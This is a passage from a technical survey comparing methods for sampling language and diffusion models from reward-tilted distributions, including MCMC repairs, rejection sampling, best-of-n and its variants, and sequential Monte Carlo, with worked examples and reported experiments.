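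| | Target | Tiny steps | α = 1.5 | Huge steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five words agree | 0.33 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 1 |
| Two neighbouring pairs differ | 0.61 | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0 |
| Four neighbouring pairs differ | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0 |
| Total variation from target | 0 | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.67 |

With very small steps, MuCoLa samples from a distribution with half the target's energy. A word changes once its vector passes the halfway point to another word's vector, so the gradient has half the effect it should. Larger steps happen to correct part of this error.

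COLD's distribution was far from the target. In this language, its density isn't well defined on its own, because exp(−U) grows without limit as all five values move in the same direction. A penalty on the square of each value fixes this without changing the target, since the square of ±1 is always 1. But the strength of the penalty changes how often all five signs agree in the continuous sampler's output, from about 6% of samples with a very strong penalty to nearly 100% with the weakest penalty that works.

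Structured Voronoi Sampling samples this language correctly and converged fastest. Its equal-volume assumption holds here because the two cells, the half-lines on either side of zero, are mirror images. Amini and colleagues deliberately made the cells equal in their own toy test too, by placing four words at the corners of a square, so neither test could have exposed the method's error on a real vocabulary.

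### Proposing words directly

The repair by Du and colleagues never leaves the set of real words. MuCoLa adds Gaussian noise and then finds the nearest word, so the probability of a given revision is another intractable volume, and the Metropolis–Hastings test can't use it. Du and colleagues instead evaluate the Gaussian formula at each word's embedding and rescale the results to sum to one:

q(x′|x) ∝ exp(−½ ∇U(x)·(x′ − x) − ‖x′ − x‖²/(2α))

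The first term favours words that the gradient predicts will lower the energy. The second penalises distant words, for which that prediction is unreliable. The formula splits into a separate factor for each position, so the sampler can propose all the new words in parallel. The Metropolis–Hastings test then corrects for the gradient's mistakes, and the chain has the right limit. (For GPT-2 they replaced the squared distance with another norm, because a few large coordinates were causing too many rejections.)

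For quadratic energies, Du and colleagues prove that a chain that skips the test approaches the target as the step size α goes to zero, but that the time it takes to get there grows exponentially in 1/α. The two words in the toy language are a distance of 2 apart, so the distance penalty multiplies the chance of changing a word by exp(−2/α), which is 0.14 at α = 1 and about 2 × 10⁻⁹ at α = 0.1.

Near convergence, the parallel proposal changed at most one word at a time and proposed no change in about 15% of steps. The later phase therefore uses a second sampler, which picks one position and always proposes a different word there.

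The most direct test of the new samplers on a real model used GPT-2 with no reward, where ordinary left-to-right sampling gives correct samples for comparison. The new samplers reached the correct average energy, while MuCoLa's energy fell at first and then settled at a wrong value. This shows that MuCoLa did not sample the target distribution in this test, but it is only partial evidence that the new samplers did, because different distributions can have the same average energy.

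To test steering, they fine-tuned GPT-2 on restaurant reviews and generated 20 review sentences of 20 tokens for each of seven kinds of food. A separate classifier checked whether the text mentioned the right food. Perplexity measures how improbable the text is under the language model, and lower values suggest more fluent text.

| Method | Right food | Perplexity | Weight on reward |
|---|---|---|---|
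| GPT-2, unsteered | 12% | 5.1 | – |
| MuCoLa | 58% | 33.1 | 2.0 |
| Structured Voronoi Sampling | 92% | 13.9 | 1.5 |
| Discrete proposal with test | 96% | 6.8 | 1.25 |
| The same, plus one-word phase | 99% | 5.2 | 1.25 |

Du and colleagues conclude that sampling the right distribution improves both fluency and control. However, the methods used different weights on the reward, which plays the role of λ, so they had different target distributions. A lower weight keeps the text closer to the base model, which could explain part of the gain in fluency. It can't explain the gain in control, because an exact sampler with a lower weight would score worse on the reward. The comparison therefore favours the corrected samplers, although 140 short sentences per method is a small test. It doesn't show that the chains had converged, because Metropolis–Hastings guarantees the correct distribution only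 in the limit.

### Later gradient methods mostly optimise

Newer work still uses gradients but mostly omits the acceptance test. In *Controlled LLM Decoding via Discrete Auto-regressive Biasing*, Pynadath and Zhang (2025) use a discrete proposal much like the one above, but apply it to a second sequence of "bias" tokens. The language model then writes a response while a penalty pulls each word toward the corresponding bias token. Their stated target is a joint distribution over both sequences, which differs from p* because the reward applies to the bias tokens and not to the response. Their algorithm doesn't sample this joint distribution exactly either, because it takes a single proposal step without testing it, picks the highest-scoring word at each position and returns the best draft it has seen. They report better control than earlier gradient methods, with comparable or better fluency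 and half the decoding time.

*Inference-time Alignment in Continuous Space* (Yuan, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) introduces Simple Energy Adaptation (SEA), whose stated target is p*. SEA starts from the base model's responses and runs Langevin dynamics on the scores for every word, as COLD does. On harmful requests to a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, SEA cut the share of harmful responses from 66% to 5.6%, while best-of-64 cut it to 44%.

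This is a large effect, but their ablations suggest that SEA is not sampling. Langevin dynamics without noise is plain gradient descent, yet removing the noise changed the average reward only from −5.61 to −5.73. Starting from random noise instead of the base model's responses lowered the average reward on a truthfulness benchmark from −3.64 to −5.11, whereas the results of a converged chain would not depend on where it started. Yuan and colleagues say that they typically run fewer steps than convergence requires.

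Lin and Zhang (2026), in *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment*, later tested SEA on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. SEA reduced the success rate of attacks from 54% to 42%, but the average helpfulness grade fell from 8.03 to 7.34. They attribute the lower helpfulness to incoherent text caused by changing the scores directly. When the model is uncertain about the next word, their own method inserts the token that the reward gradient ranks highest and keeps the best-scoring of several continuations. This method is openly a search for high reward and has no target distribution.

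Activation steering, which adds a vector to a language model's internal activations as it writes, is not in general derived from a reward-tilted target either. The user chooses the vector's direction and size, but not a reward r or strength λ that would determine how often each text should appear. Any sampler's distribution q can be written as an exact tilt of p by setting λr = log(q/p), provided q produces only texts that p can produce, so describing the steered distribution this way explains nothing about steering.

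Even without steering, it is hard to know whether a diffusion language model's sampler is correct. *Is Your Diffusion Sampler Actually Correct?* (2026) proposes a framework for testing this in controlled settings.

### Markov chains without gradients

The clearest recent successor to Du and colleagues' repair uses no gradient at all. Faria and Smith (2025), in *Sample, Don't Search*, propose QAlign, which picks a random position in the current text, deletes everything from there on, and lets the base model write a new ending. Because the proposal comes from the base model, p cancels out of the Metropolis–Hastings ratio, and the acceptance probability becomes

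min{1, exp(λ [r(new) − r(old)]) · length(old)/length(new)}

At λ = 1, a new text of the same length whose reward is lower by 1 has a 37% chance of acceptance. The method needs only the ability to request continuations, so it works on a model whose weights are private, and p* is its exact limit. (Zhao and colleagues' sequential Monte Carlo for text has the same target.)

Faria and Smith tested QAlign on five benchmarks of mathematics, knowledge, truthfulness and instruction-following, with 1,024 samples per question. It averaged 67.1% accuracy, compared with 53.5% for best-of-n. But QAlign's answer is a vote over all the texts in the chain, while best-of-n uses only one text, so part of the gap may come from voting. Weighted voting is a fairer comparison. It draws independent texts from the base model, weights each by exp(λr), and has the same limit as QAlign. It scored 59.2%, though none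 of these accuracy figures measures the distance from p*.

Similar chains can sample from other target distributions. *Aligning Large Vision-Language Models at Test Time* (2026) adapts the approach to models that read images, revising the text in blocks to save computation. It also describes work by Karan and Du that samples from a distribution proportional to p(x)^γ, where p is the base model. This is also a reward-tilted distribution, with log p(x) as the reward and λ = γ − 1, so it doesn't need a separate reward model.

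QAlign's weakness is speed. The chain can change the first token only when it picks the first position at random, and it then has to redraw the whole text. For a text of 200 tokens, this happens about five times in 1,024 steps. If a high reward depends on an unusual opening, the chain can reach it only when the base model produces that opening by chance.

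## How close do rejection sampling and best-of-n come?

The samplers discussed so far change an output while the model generates it, or revise it afterwards. A simpler approach is to let the base model finish several outputs and use the reward only to choose among them. This requires neither h nor a gradient, and works for text, images and models whose weights are private. Rejection sampling draws from the reward-tilted distribution exactly, but may take an enormous number of draws. Best-of-n takes a fixed number of draws, but generally samples a different distribution.

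### Rejection sampling

Suppose that no output has a reward above r_max. Rejection sampling then works as follows:

1. Draw x from the base model.
2. Accept x with probability exp(λ(r(x) − r_max)).
3. After a rejection, discard x and start again.

In a single round, the probability of drawing x and accepting it is p(x) exp(λ(r(x) − r_max)), which equals p*(x) · Z exp(−λ r_max). The second factor is the same for every x, so the accepted draws follow p* exactly. The procedure doesn't require knowing Z, which is why *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling* (2026) uses rejection sampling as a basic building block for exact draws.

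The factor Z exp(−λ r_max) is also the overall probability of acceptance. The average number of draws is therefore

M = exp(λ r_max) / Z,

which is also the largest factor by which the tilt raises the probability of any output. In the fox example, the sampler accepts every arctic fox and one red fox in nine. That is 10% of all draws from each kind, so half of the accepted foxes are arctic, and each sample takes five draws on average.

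The number of draws rejection sampling needs can grow very quickly with dimension. Suppose the base model is N(0, 1) and the reward is −(x − 2)², with λ = 1. The highest possible reward is 0, so the sampler accepts x with probability exp(−(x − 2)²). The average acceptance probability under the base model is exp(−4/3)/√3 ≈ 0.152, or about 6.6 draws per sample. Now suppose the output has ten independent coordinates like this one, and the total reward is the sum of their rewards. The exponential of a sum is a product, so the acceptance probability is 0.152¹⁰ ≈ 7 × 10⁻⁹, and one sample takes about 150 million draws. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) identifies this as the main difficulty with the method, since the expected number of draws per sample often grows exponentially with the dimension.

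High dimension alone doesn't make rejection sampling slow, though. If the reward always lies between 0 and 1, then Z is at least 1 and M is at most e^λ, so each accepted sample takes at most e^λ draws on average, however long the text or large the image. That bound is 7.4 draws at λ = 2 and about 22,000 at λ = 10. In the Gaussian example, the number of draws grows with dimension because each added coordinate widens the range of the total reward.

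The term "rejection sampling" can be confusing because, in work on language models, it often means generating many completions and fine-tuning on those with the highest scores, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* notes that many papers use the term for best-of-n. *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization* (2023) points out that as λ grows without limit, true rejection sampling accepts only the response with the highest reward, as best-of-n does.

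### A guessed bound and a limited number of draws

For a learned reward model, r_max may be unknown. Overestimating it by Δ keeps rejection sampling exact but multiplies the average number of draws by exp(λΔ). In the fox example, guessing 2 instead of 1 raises the average from 5 draws to 45.

A guess that is too low biases the samples. The formula then gives some outputs an acceptance probability above 1, which the sampler has to treat as 1. This is equivalent to lowering every reward above the guess to the guess, so the sampler draws from the tilted distribution for this clipped reward. With a guess of 0.5, the sampler accepts every arctic fox and a third of the red ones, so 25% of the foxes it accepts are arctic instead of 50%.

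A limit on the number of draws need not bias the sampler if it can return nothing, because the samples it accepts still follow p*. But most users want an output every time. Suppose the fox sampler stops after N draws and returns a rejected fox if it has accepted none. All N draws are rejected with probability 0.8^N, and every rejected fox is red. With N = 4, this happens 41% of the time, and 29.5% of the returned foxes are arctic. With N = 20, 49.4% are arctic.

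Shin, Jun and Pang (2026), in *Uniform Race*, study the two errors together. If the sampler uses a threshold T in place of M, the total variation distance from p* is at most about

2 · (probability lost to clipping) + exp(−N/T).

A low threshold clips more, and a high one makes it more likely that the draws run out. In *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025), the user supplies the threshold and an error tolerance. The best threshold depends on p and r, and it may not be possible to work it out from the draws, because they may never include the outputs with the largest weights.

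Shin and colleagues propose a rule called uniform race, which needs no threshold. It divides exp(λ r) for each of the N draws by an independent random number between 0 and 1, then returns the draw with the largest result. They prove that its total variation error is at most (1 − 1/M)^N, although the rule doesn't use M. A Metropolis–Hastings chain that starts from a base draw and proposes a completely new output at every step has exactly the same final distribution after N draws in total.

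Uniform race works without knowing the bound M, but it still needs many draws when M is large. Shin and colleagues show that no method that returns one of N base draws can guarantee a smaller error than uniform race for all problems with the same M. In the worst case, the target puts all its probability on an output that the base model produces with probability 1/M, and no selection rule can return that output unless it is among the N draws.

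The same reasoning applies to every selection method. A method can only return an output that is among its N draws, so it can make that output at most N times as probable as it was under p. In the Gaussian example with ten coordinates, about 90% of the target's probability lies on outputs that the tilt makes more than 1,000 times as probable as they were under p, so no selection method can come close to the target distribution with 1,000 draws.

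### What best-of-n samples

Best-of-n draws n outputs and returns the one with the highest reward. To find its distribution, let F(t) be the probability that a single base draw has a reward of at most t. If ties have zero probability, a draw x wins when the other n − 1 draws all score lower, which has probability F(r(x))^(n−1). Any of the n draws could be the winner, so the density of the output is

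qₙ(x) = n · p(x) · F(r(x))^(n−1).

For a finite set of outputs with distinct rewards, *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) gives the exact probability that best-of-n returns output x as Fⁿ − (F⁻)ⁿ. F is the chance that a base draw scores no higher than x, and F⁻ is the chance that it scores strictly lower.

The KL divergence from the base model follows from the density. Let u = F(r(x)) be the percentile of an output's reward. Under p it is uniform between 0 and 1, and under best-of-n it has density n·u^(n−1), for which the average of log u is −1/n. So

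KL(qₙ‖p) = E[log(n·u^(n−1))] = log n − (n − 1)/n.

The KL divergence of the best-of-n distribution from the base model is 0.64 nats for n = 4, 3.17 for n = 64 and 5.91 for n = 1,000. These values are the same for any model and any continuous reward.

The formula is only an upper bound when outputs are discrete, though early papers treated it as always exact, and it can be far from the true value. Best-of-4 on the foxes has a KL divergence of 0.22 nats, about a third of what the formula gives. As n grows, the formula increases without limit, but the true divergence can't exceed log 10 ≈ 2.30, which it approaches as the selected fox becomes almost certain to be arctic. *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings* (2026) gives the general limit for a pool of m equally likely outputs. If k of them tie for the highest reward, the divergence never exceeds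 log(m/k), so a reward with many tied top scores keeps best-of-n close to the base model.

Best-of-n matches rejection sampling when the reward only marks outputs as acceptable or not and the sampler breaks ties at random. If at least one of the n draws is acceptable, best-of-n then returns an exact sample from the distribution of acceptable outputs. It fails when no draw is acceptable, but unlike step-by-step filtering, it doesn't distort the relative probabilities of acceptable outputs.

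### Ranks and sizes

For other rewards, best-of-n has no parameter λ, so a fair comparison has to choose one. The usual choice is the λ that gives the tilted distribution the same KL divergence from p. When the two divergences are equal, the identity that defines the target's optimality reduces to

KL(qₙ‖p*) = λ · (mean reward of p* − mean reward of best-of-n).

Suppose the reward is uniform on [0, 1] under the base model. Best-of-4 then has a mean reward of 4/5 and a divergence of 0.636 nats from the base model. The tilt with the same divergence has λ ≈ 4.92 and a mean reward of 0.804, so best-of-4 is about 0.02 nats from it. Compared with the tilt, best-of-4 gives a little less probability to the very best and very worst outputs and a little more to those in between.

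The agreement depends heavily on the reward distribution. The table repeats the calculation for a reward that is standard normal under p.

| Reward under the base model | n | Mean reward, tilt | Mean reward, best-of-n | KL(qₙ‖p*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform on [0, 1] | 4 | 0.804 | 0.800 | 0.02 |
| Uniform on [0, 1] | 1,000 | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.0000005 |
| Standard normal | 4 | 1.13 | 1.03 | 0.11 |
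| Standard normal | 1,000 | 3.44 | 3.24 | 0.67 |
| Standard normal | 1,000,000 | 5.06 | 4.86 | 1.0 |

As n grows, best-of-n becomes almost exact if rewards are uniform, but moves slowly away from the target if they are normal. Tilting a standard normal distribution of rewards shifts it upward by λ and leaves its standard deviation at 1. The reward of the best of 1,000 draws has a standard deviation of about 0.35, so best-of-n produces less varied rewards than the target.

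Best-of-n differs from the reward-tilted distribution because it uses only the ranking of the rewards, while the tilt depends on their size. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) gives an example with three outputs, for which we can calculate both distributions.

| Reward | Base model | Best-of-4 | Tilt with the same KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.016 | 75% | 32% | 47% |
| 0.164 | 20% | 50% | 19% |
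| 0.820 | 5% | 19% | 34% |

The middle output is hardly better than the worst one, so the tilt leaves its share almost unchanged. Best-of-4 raises that share to 50%, because the middle output outranks the most common one, however small the margin. As a result, best-of-4 has a mean reward of 0.24, while the tilt reaches 0.32 at the same divergence from the base model. If the middle reward were 0.8 instead of 0.164, best-of-4 would produce the same distribution, but the tilted distribution would change a great deal.

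Best-of-n uses only the ranking of the rewards, not their size, which is convenient when the scale of the reward is arbitrary. It doesn't matter whether a score of 8 is twice as good as a score of 4. But best-of-n also selects the same sample from a set of candidates when the reward is replaced by any increasing function of it, even though these functions generally have different tilted distributions.

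One can still describe best-of-n as an exact tilt, though for another reward. Its density is p(x) multiplied by n·exp((n − 1) log F(r(x))), so for continuous rewards it is the tilted distribution for the reward log F, the log of the percentile, at strength n − 1. It matches the tilt for the original reward only if log F is a linear function of r. Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026), in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory*, prove this condition for outputs of a single symbol: the two distributions are identical if and only if

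F(r) = exp(λ(r − b)/(n − 1)) for r ≤ b.

This means that the reward has a maximum b and that outputs fall short of b by exponentially distributed amounts. This explains the good result for uniform rewards. The uniform distribution function u is close to exp(u − 1) near the maximum reward of 1, and for large n nearly all selected outputs have rewards in that range.

An exact match requires continuous rewards, but Balasundaram and Rameshwar also measure the gap for a discrete vocabulary. For d equally likely words with rewards of the ideal shape, they find that the KL divergence between best-of-n and the tilt is approximately n/(8(n − 2)d²) when n ≥ 4. For n = 10 and 100 words, that is about 0.000016 nats. So having finitely many outputs adds little divergence if the rewards have the right shape, but there is no particular reason to expect that shape from a real reward model.

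### Drawing a random number of outputs

In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) bring best-of-n closer to the reward-tilted distribution by making n random. Their method, best-of-Poisson, sets n to a draw from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, plus 1 so that there is always at least one output.

For rewards that are uniform on [0, 1], the distribution is easy to derive. The best reward is at most x if the guaranteed draw scores at most x and so do all the extra ones. The guaranteed draw contributes a probability of x, and averaging over the Poisson number of extra draws contributes exp(−μ(1 − x)). Differentiating the product gives the density

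(1 + μx) exp(μ(x − 1)).

The exponential factor is a tilt of strength μ, and the factor in front changes comparatively slowly. Khalaf and colleagues choose λ so that the tilt has the same mean reward as best-of-Poisson, and find numerically that best-of-Poisson's KL divergence from the base model exceeds the tilt's by at most 0.007 nats. When the mean rewards are equal, this difference is also the KL divergence from best-of-Poisson to the tilt. For the mean reward of 0.804 in the earlier example, μ is about 3.8, so best-of-Poisson uses 4.8 draws on average, and comes within 0.001 nats of the tilt.

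The parameter μ can also take any positive value, whereas best-of-n has no setting between n = 1, which leaves the model unchanged, and n = 2, which already has a divergence of 0.19 nats for continuous rewards.

Khalaf and colleagues regard the assumption of uniform rewards as a small restriction, since one can replace each reward with its percentile. This replacement doesn't affect best-of-Poisson, which uses only ranks, but it changes the target p* into the distribution tilted by percentile. That tilt can raise one output's probability relative to another's by at most a factor of e^λ, whereas the original target has no such limit when rewards are normally distributed. Best-of-Poisson is therefore a very good sampler for tilting by percentile, but it has no comparable guarantee for tilting by the reward itself.

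### Long texts

For long outputs there is a theorem that appears to put best-of-n on a much firmer footing. Yang, Salamatian and colleagues (2024), in *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment*, consider texts of m tokens under two assumptions. The base model picks every token independently from the same distribution, and the reward of a text is a sum of rewards for its tokens. They set n = exp(mδ) and compare best-of-n with the tilted distribution whose divergence from the base model is mδ, or δ nats per token. As m goes to infinity,

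KL(best-of-n ‖ tilt) / m → 0.

The proof uses the frequency of each token in the winning text. With exp(mδ) draws, these frequencies converge to the token probabilities under the tilted distribution. Since the reward is a sum over tokens, best-of-n and the tilted distribution then have the same reward per token. Two distributions with nearly the same reward and the same limit on divergence must be close.

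This explains why best-of-n does well in comparisons of reward against KL divergence. It is a weaker reason to think that best-of-n samples p* than it first appears, partly because long texts need so many draws. At δ = 0.1, a text of 100 tokens requires about 22,000 draws and one of 500 tokens about 5 × 10²¹. If n stays fixed while texts get longer, δ shrinks toward zero and best-of-n barely steers each token.

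The theorem also divides the divergence by the length, so the total divergence may keep growing as texts get longer. If each of m positions contributed an independent, normally distributed reward, the total reward would also be normal, and the lower rows of the table on rewards would apply. In those rows, the divergence from the target grows roughly like ½ log log n, which is ½ log m plus a constant when n = exp(mδ). Divided by m, this goes to zero, as in the theorem, but the two distributions over whole texts become easier to tell apart as m grows.

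Yang and colleagues note that best-of-n breaks the independence of the tokens, which the tilt preserves in their setting. In an example with two-token texts, best-of-2 puts the highest-scoring token at a given position with probability 0.334 and at both positions with probability 0.078. If the positions were independent, the probability for both would be 0.112.

They also ran numerical checks with randomly generated models and rewards. For vocabularies of more than 1,000 symbols, the total KL divergence between the two distributions stayed below 0.01 nats for every n up to 1,000, and for fewer than 10 symbols it stayed below 0.5 nats. Even a divergence below 0.5 nats can correspond to a large change in the probabilities, as in the three-output example above, where the divergence is 0.24 nats at n = 4.

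Balasundaram and Rameshwar drop the assumption that tokens are independent and let each one depend on a fixed number of earlier tokens. The reward is a sum of terms that each depend on neighbouring stretches of text, such as a penalty for repetition. With n = exp(mδ) as before, the divergence per token again goes to zero. A language model with a limited context window technically meets the first condition. But it has far more possible contexts than any text has tokens, so a limit in which the text revisits its contexts many times has little bearing on an ordinary answer. Many rewards, such as whether a proof is correct, don't meet the second condition because they aren't sums of local scores.

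### Soft best-of-n

If the number of draws is fixed in advance and the goal is to sample from p*, soft best-of-n is a more direct fix than making n random. It draws n outputs and picks one at random, choosing output i with probability proportional to exp(λ r(xᵢ)). Statisticians have long known this procedure as sampling importance resampling. With n = 1 it returns a base draw, as λ grows it approaches best-of-n, and for a fixed λ it converges to p* as n grows. Unlike best-of-n, it uses the size of the rewards, and it has separate parameters for the target (λ) and the amount of computation (n).

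*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* derives the distribution of the output. An output x has probability

p(x) exp(λ r(x)) · E[1/A],

where A is the average exponential reward of a batch that contains x and n − 1 fresh draws. If A were always equal to Z, this would be p*(x) exactly. In a finite batch, A varies from one batch to the next, and a high-reward x also raises the average by which the formula divides its own weight. High-reward outputs therefore end up a little too rare. The paper bounds the effect by

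KL(p*‖soft best-of-n) ≤ log(1 + C/n),

where C is the variance of exp(λ r) under the base model divided by the square of its mean. For large n this is about C/n. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, C is at most sinh²(λ/2), which is 1.4 at λ = 2 and about 5,500 at λ = 10.

The fox example shows how the methods compare in practice. The table gives the share of arctic foxes, which should be 50%.

| Draws | Best-of-n | Soft best-of-n | Uniform race |
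|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 4 | 34.4% | 26.6% | 29.5% |
| 20 | 87.8% | 44.1% | 49.4% |
| 100 | 100.0% | 48.9% | 50.0% |

As n increases, best-of-n passes the target between n = 6 and n = 7. Each increase in n both adds computation and strengthens the steering, and a large n can lower the quality that the reward was meant to measure. With the other two methods, more draws only bring the output closer to the chosen target.

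Soft best-of-n still converges more slowly than it has to. As Shin and colleagues explain, it picks from each batch in what look like the right proportions, but some batches contain no arctic fox, and it does nothing to make up for them. Uniform race corrects part of the shortage by picking arctic foxes more often from the batches that have them. They prove that the total variation error of uniform race is never larger than that of soft best-of-n, for any target and any number of draws. In examples with two kinds of output, the error of uniform race falls exponentially with n, while that of soft best-of-n falls like 1/n.

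An error of order 1/n in the probabilities also means the KL bound is loose here. For the foxes at n = 20, the bound is 0.085 nats and the true divergence is 0.007. This example doesn't support the claim in *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* that the 1/n rate for KL is sharp, so the result is safer to use as an upper bound.

Shin and colleagues tested the selection rules on responses by a 3-billion-parameter Llama model to school mathematics problems. For each problem, they generated a fixed pool of responses and scored them with a reward model. They defined the target as the tilted distribution over that pool so that they could measure the total variation error. On the problem they show in detail, uniform race had a lower error than soft best-of-n at both steering strengths and was comparable to rejection sampling with the exact bound. At the stronger setting, λ ≈ 6.7, soft best-of-n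 nearly matched the target's accuracy when the number of draws was large, so a sampler can get the right share of correct answers while its distribution over responses still differs from the target. The experiment compares ways of choosing from a pool and doesn't measure how well a pool of that size represents everything the model could write.

Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026), in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, use soft best-of-n for a wider family of targets, proportional to p(x)^α exp(λ r(x)). The draws still come from p, so the selection weight needs an extra factor of p(x)^(α−1). The same bound of order 1/n applies, but its constant now depends on how much this factor varies.

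For whole texts or high-dimensional outputs, the size of C is usually the obstacle. If the parts of an output are independent and the reward is a sum over them, 1 + C is a product with one factor per part. In the Gaussian example, C is 2.9 for one coordinate and about 810,000 for ten. The bound guarantees a divergence of at most 0.01 nats with about 290 draws in one dimension and 81 million in ten. Rejection sampling in ten dimensions needs 150 million draws for an exact sample, which is the same order of magnitude.

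*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* points to a solution for the special case in which the parts of an output are independent and each has its own reward. The sampler can draw n candidates for the first part, choose one, and go on to the next. The number of candidates needed for a given accuracy per part then no longer depends on the number of parts. With ten Gaussian coordinates, drawing 290 candidates for each, or 2,900 single-coordinate draws in all, would guarantee a total divergence of at most 0.1 nats. Most rewards can't be split this way, however, so choosing the early parts of an output correctly usually requires an estimate of h.

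## Does sequential Monte Carlo correct the bias?

Every practical estimate of h is wrong to some extent. Sequential Monte Carlo (SMC) uses such an estimate and corrects for its errors with weights. It runs K generations, called particles, in parallel, and repeatedly copies the promising ones and drops others.

Let x be an unfinished output and x′ its next state, one denoising step or one token later. The base model moves from x to x′ with probability p(x′|x). The sampler may follow a different rule q(x′|x), called the proposal, such as a denoising step with a reward gradient added. Let ĥ be any positive estimate of h that equals exp(λ r) once the output is finished. The algorithm has five steps:

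1. Start K particles as the base model would, and give each the weight ĥ(x).
2. Resample: draw K particles from the current ones, with replacement and with probabilities proportional to their weights.
3. Propose: move each particle to a new state x′ drawn from q(x′|x).
4. Weight: give each particle the new weight W = [p(x′|x) / q(x′|x)] · [ĥ(x′) / ĥ(x)].
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the outputs are finished, then pick one particle with probability proportional to its weight.

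The ratio p/q corrects for the difference between the proposal and the base model. If q makes a move twice as likely as the base model does, the ratio halves the particle's weight. The ratio of the ĥ values raises the weight when a move improves the expected outcome. Over a whole path, the intermediate values of ĥ cancel, and the weights multiply to exp(λ r) · p(path)/q(path). Weighting the paths that q produces by this factor gives p(path) exp(λ r), so the finished outputs follow p* for any ĥ and any q that can reach every output p* can.

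In the two-word example with λ = log 9, the target starts with A 18% of the time. The exact values of h are 1.8 after A and 8.2 after B. Suppose ĥ uses the average reward instead of the soft value, so that it is 9^0.1 ≈ 1.25 after A and 9^0.9 ≈ 7.22 after B. A sampler that picks the first word in proportion to p·ĥ then starts with A 14.7% of the time. If it picks the second word in proportion to p exp(λ r), the weight at that step is h/ĥ, which is 1.445 after A and 1.135 after B. Multiplying 14.7% and 85.3% by these weights and rescaling gives A a probability of exactly 18%, which matches the target.

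The correction works by comparing particles, so it does nothing when K = 1. If the proposal is the base model and ĥ stays at 1 until the end, there is no reason to resample before then, and SMC reduces to soft best-of-n.

### Guidance as a proposal

*Practical and Asymptotically Exact Conditional Sampling in Diffusion Models* (Wu, Trippe and colleagues, 2023) introduces the Twisted Diffusion Sampler (TDS), which uses biased guidance as the proposal. TDS targets p(x|y), the base model's distribution given an observation or label y. Like DPS, it estimates h by ĥ = p(y|x̂₀), where x̂₀ is the denoised prediction. The proposal q(x′|x) is a Gaussian denoising step whose mean includes the gradient of log ĥ. The base model's step p(x′|x) is also a Gaussian with a known mean, so the weight is easy to calculate. With one particle, TDS is ordinary gradient guidance.

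Under regularity conditions, the weighted particles provably converge to the target as the number of particles K goes to infinity, however inaccurate the gradient is. The target is the reward-tilted version of the distribution that the model actually samples from, with its learned score and finite number of steps.

For the same reason, the weights also correct the bias from rescaling the gradient to unit length, stopping guidance early or using the wrong guidance strength. Each of these changes q, so the sampler must compute the weights with the q it actually used. The steps must also be random, because a deterministic step has no density to put in the ratio.

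Wu and colleagues tested TDS on a two-dimensional Gaussian with exact scores, where they could calculate the correct mean numerically. They conditioned on a noisy measurement of the point's distance from the origin, on the value of one coordinate, or on a value that could belong to either coordinate. In all three tasks, the mean squared error of TDS fell in proportion to 1/K. Gradient guidance had a substantial error that did not shrink with more samples.

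Their other experiments don't have a known target. When they steered a model of handwritten digits toward the digit 7, most of the guided images did not look like a 7, while TDS with 64 particles produced clear ones. Accuracy rose with K until it was nearly perfect. However, the same classifier defined the reward and measured accuracy, so this measure could not reveal reward hacking. A version that used the same proposal but applied the weights only at the end did about as well, so resampling along the way added little in this test.

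The TDS experiments also included protein design, where a new structure, the scaffold, must hold a small functional part in place. TDS used 8 particles to steer FrameDiff, a protein model not trained for this task, and was compared with RFdiffusion, a model trained for it. Each had the higher success rate on 11 of 24 problems, and both failed on the other two. TDS mostly did better on scaffolds shorter than 100 residues, and RFdiffusion on longer ones. These runs doubled log ĥ, which also doubles λ if the doubling applies at the last step, so the results show that the method is useful but not that it samples the intended distribution.

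The worse the gradient, the more the weights have to correct. The usual measure is the effective sample size, (ΣW)²/ΣW², which equals the number of particles, K, when all the weights are equal and is close to 1 when one particle has nearly all the weight. In the earlier Gaussian example, the base model is N(0, 1) and the target is N(2, 0.33). Reweighting finished outputs of the base model gives an effective sample size of about 7 per 100 particles. DPS with fresh noise at each step produces N(2.59, 0.25), and reweighting its outputs gives at most about 10 per 100. Guidance moves the particles to roughly the right place, but their mean is too high and their variance too low, so the few that land well below the target's mean need very large weights. With reward damping, the proposal already samples p*, so all 100 particles have equal weight.

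### Feynman–Kac methods

Several later methods are named after the Feynman–Kac formula, which relates weighted random paths to how a distribution changes over time. Singhal, Horvitz and colleagues (2025), in *A General Framework for Inference-time Scaling and Steering of Diffusion Models*, replace ĥ(x′)/ĥ(x) with a more general factor, called a potential, which can depend on the particle's whole history. The potentials must multiply to exp(λ r) by the end, and many choices satisfy this. The method doesn't require gradients, so it also works for text diffusion models and for rewards that have no derivative.

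With 8 particles, this method raised the share of toxic texts from a diffusion language model from 0.3% to 64.7%. Choosing among 8 finished texts could have raised it to at most 2.4%, 8 times the original share, so copying promising drafts partway through must account for most of the increase. We don't know what share of texts would be toxic under p*, so we can't say whether 64.7% is too high or too low.

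Skreta, Akhound-Sadegh and colleagues (2025), in *Feynman-Kac Correctors in Diffusion*, correct classifier-free guidance. They take the distributions that guidance was supposed to follow at each noise level and calculate how each should turn into the next. The guided movement accounts for part of the change, and the remainder becomes a weight. Over a short time dt, a particle's log-weight grows by

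(σ²/2) · w(1 + w) · ‖∇ log pₜ(x|z) − ∇ log pₜ(x)‖² dt,

where w is the guidance weight from the earlier formula and σ sets the amount of fresh noise. The sampler has already computed both scores, so the correction needs no extra network evaluations. It vanishes at w = 0, where guidance is exact.

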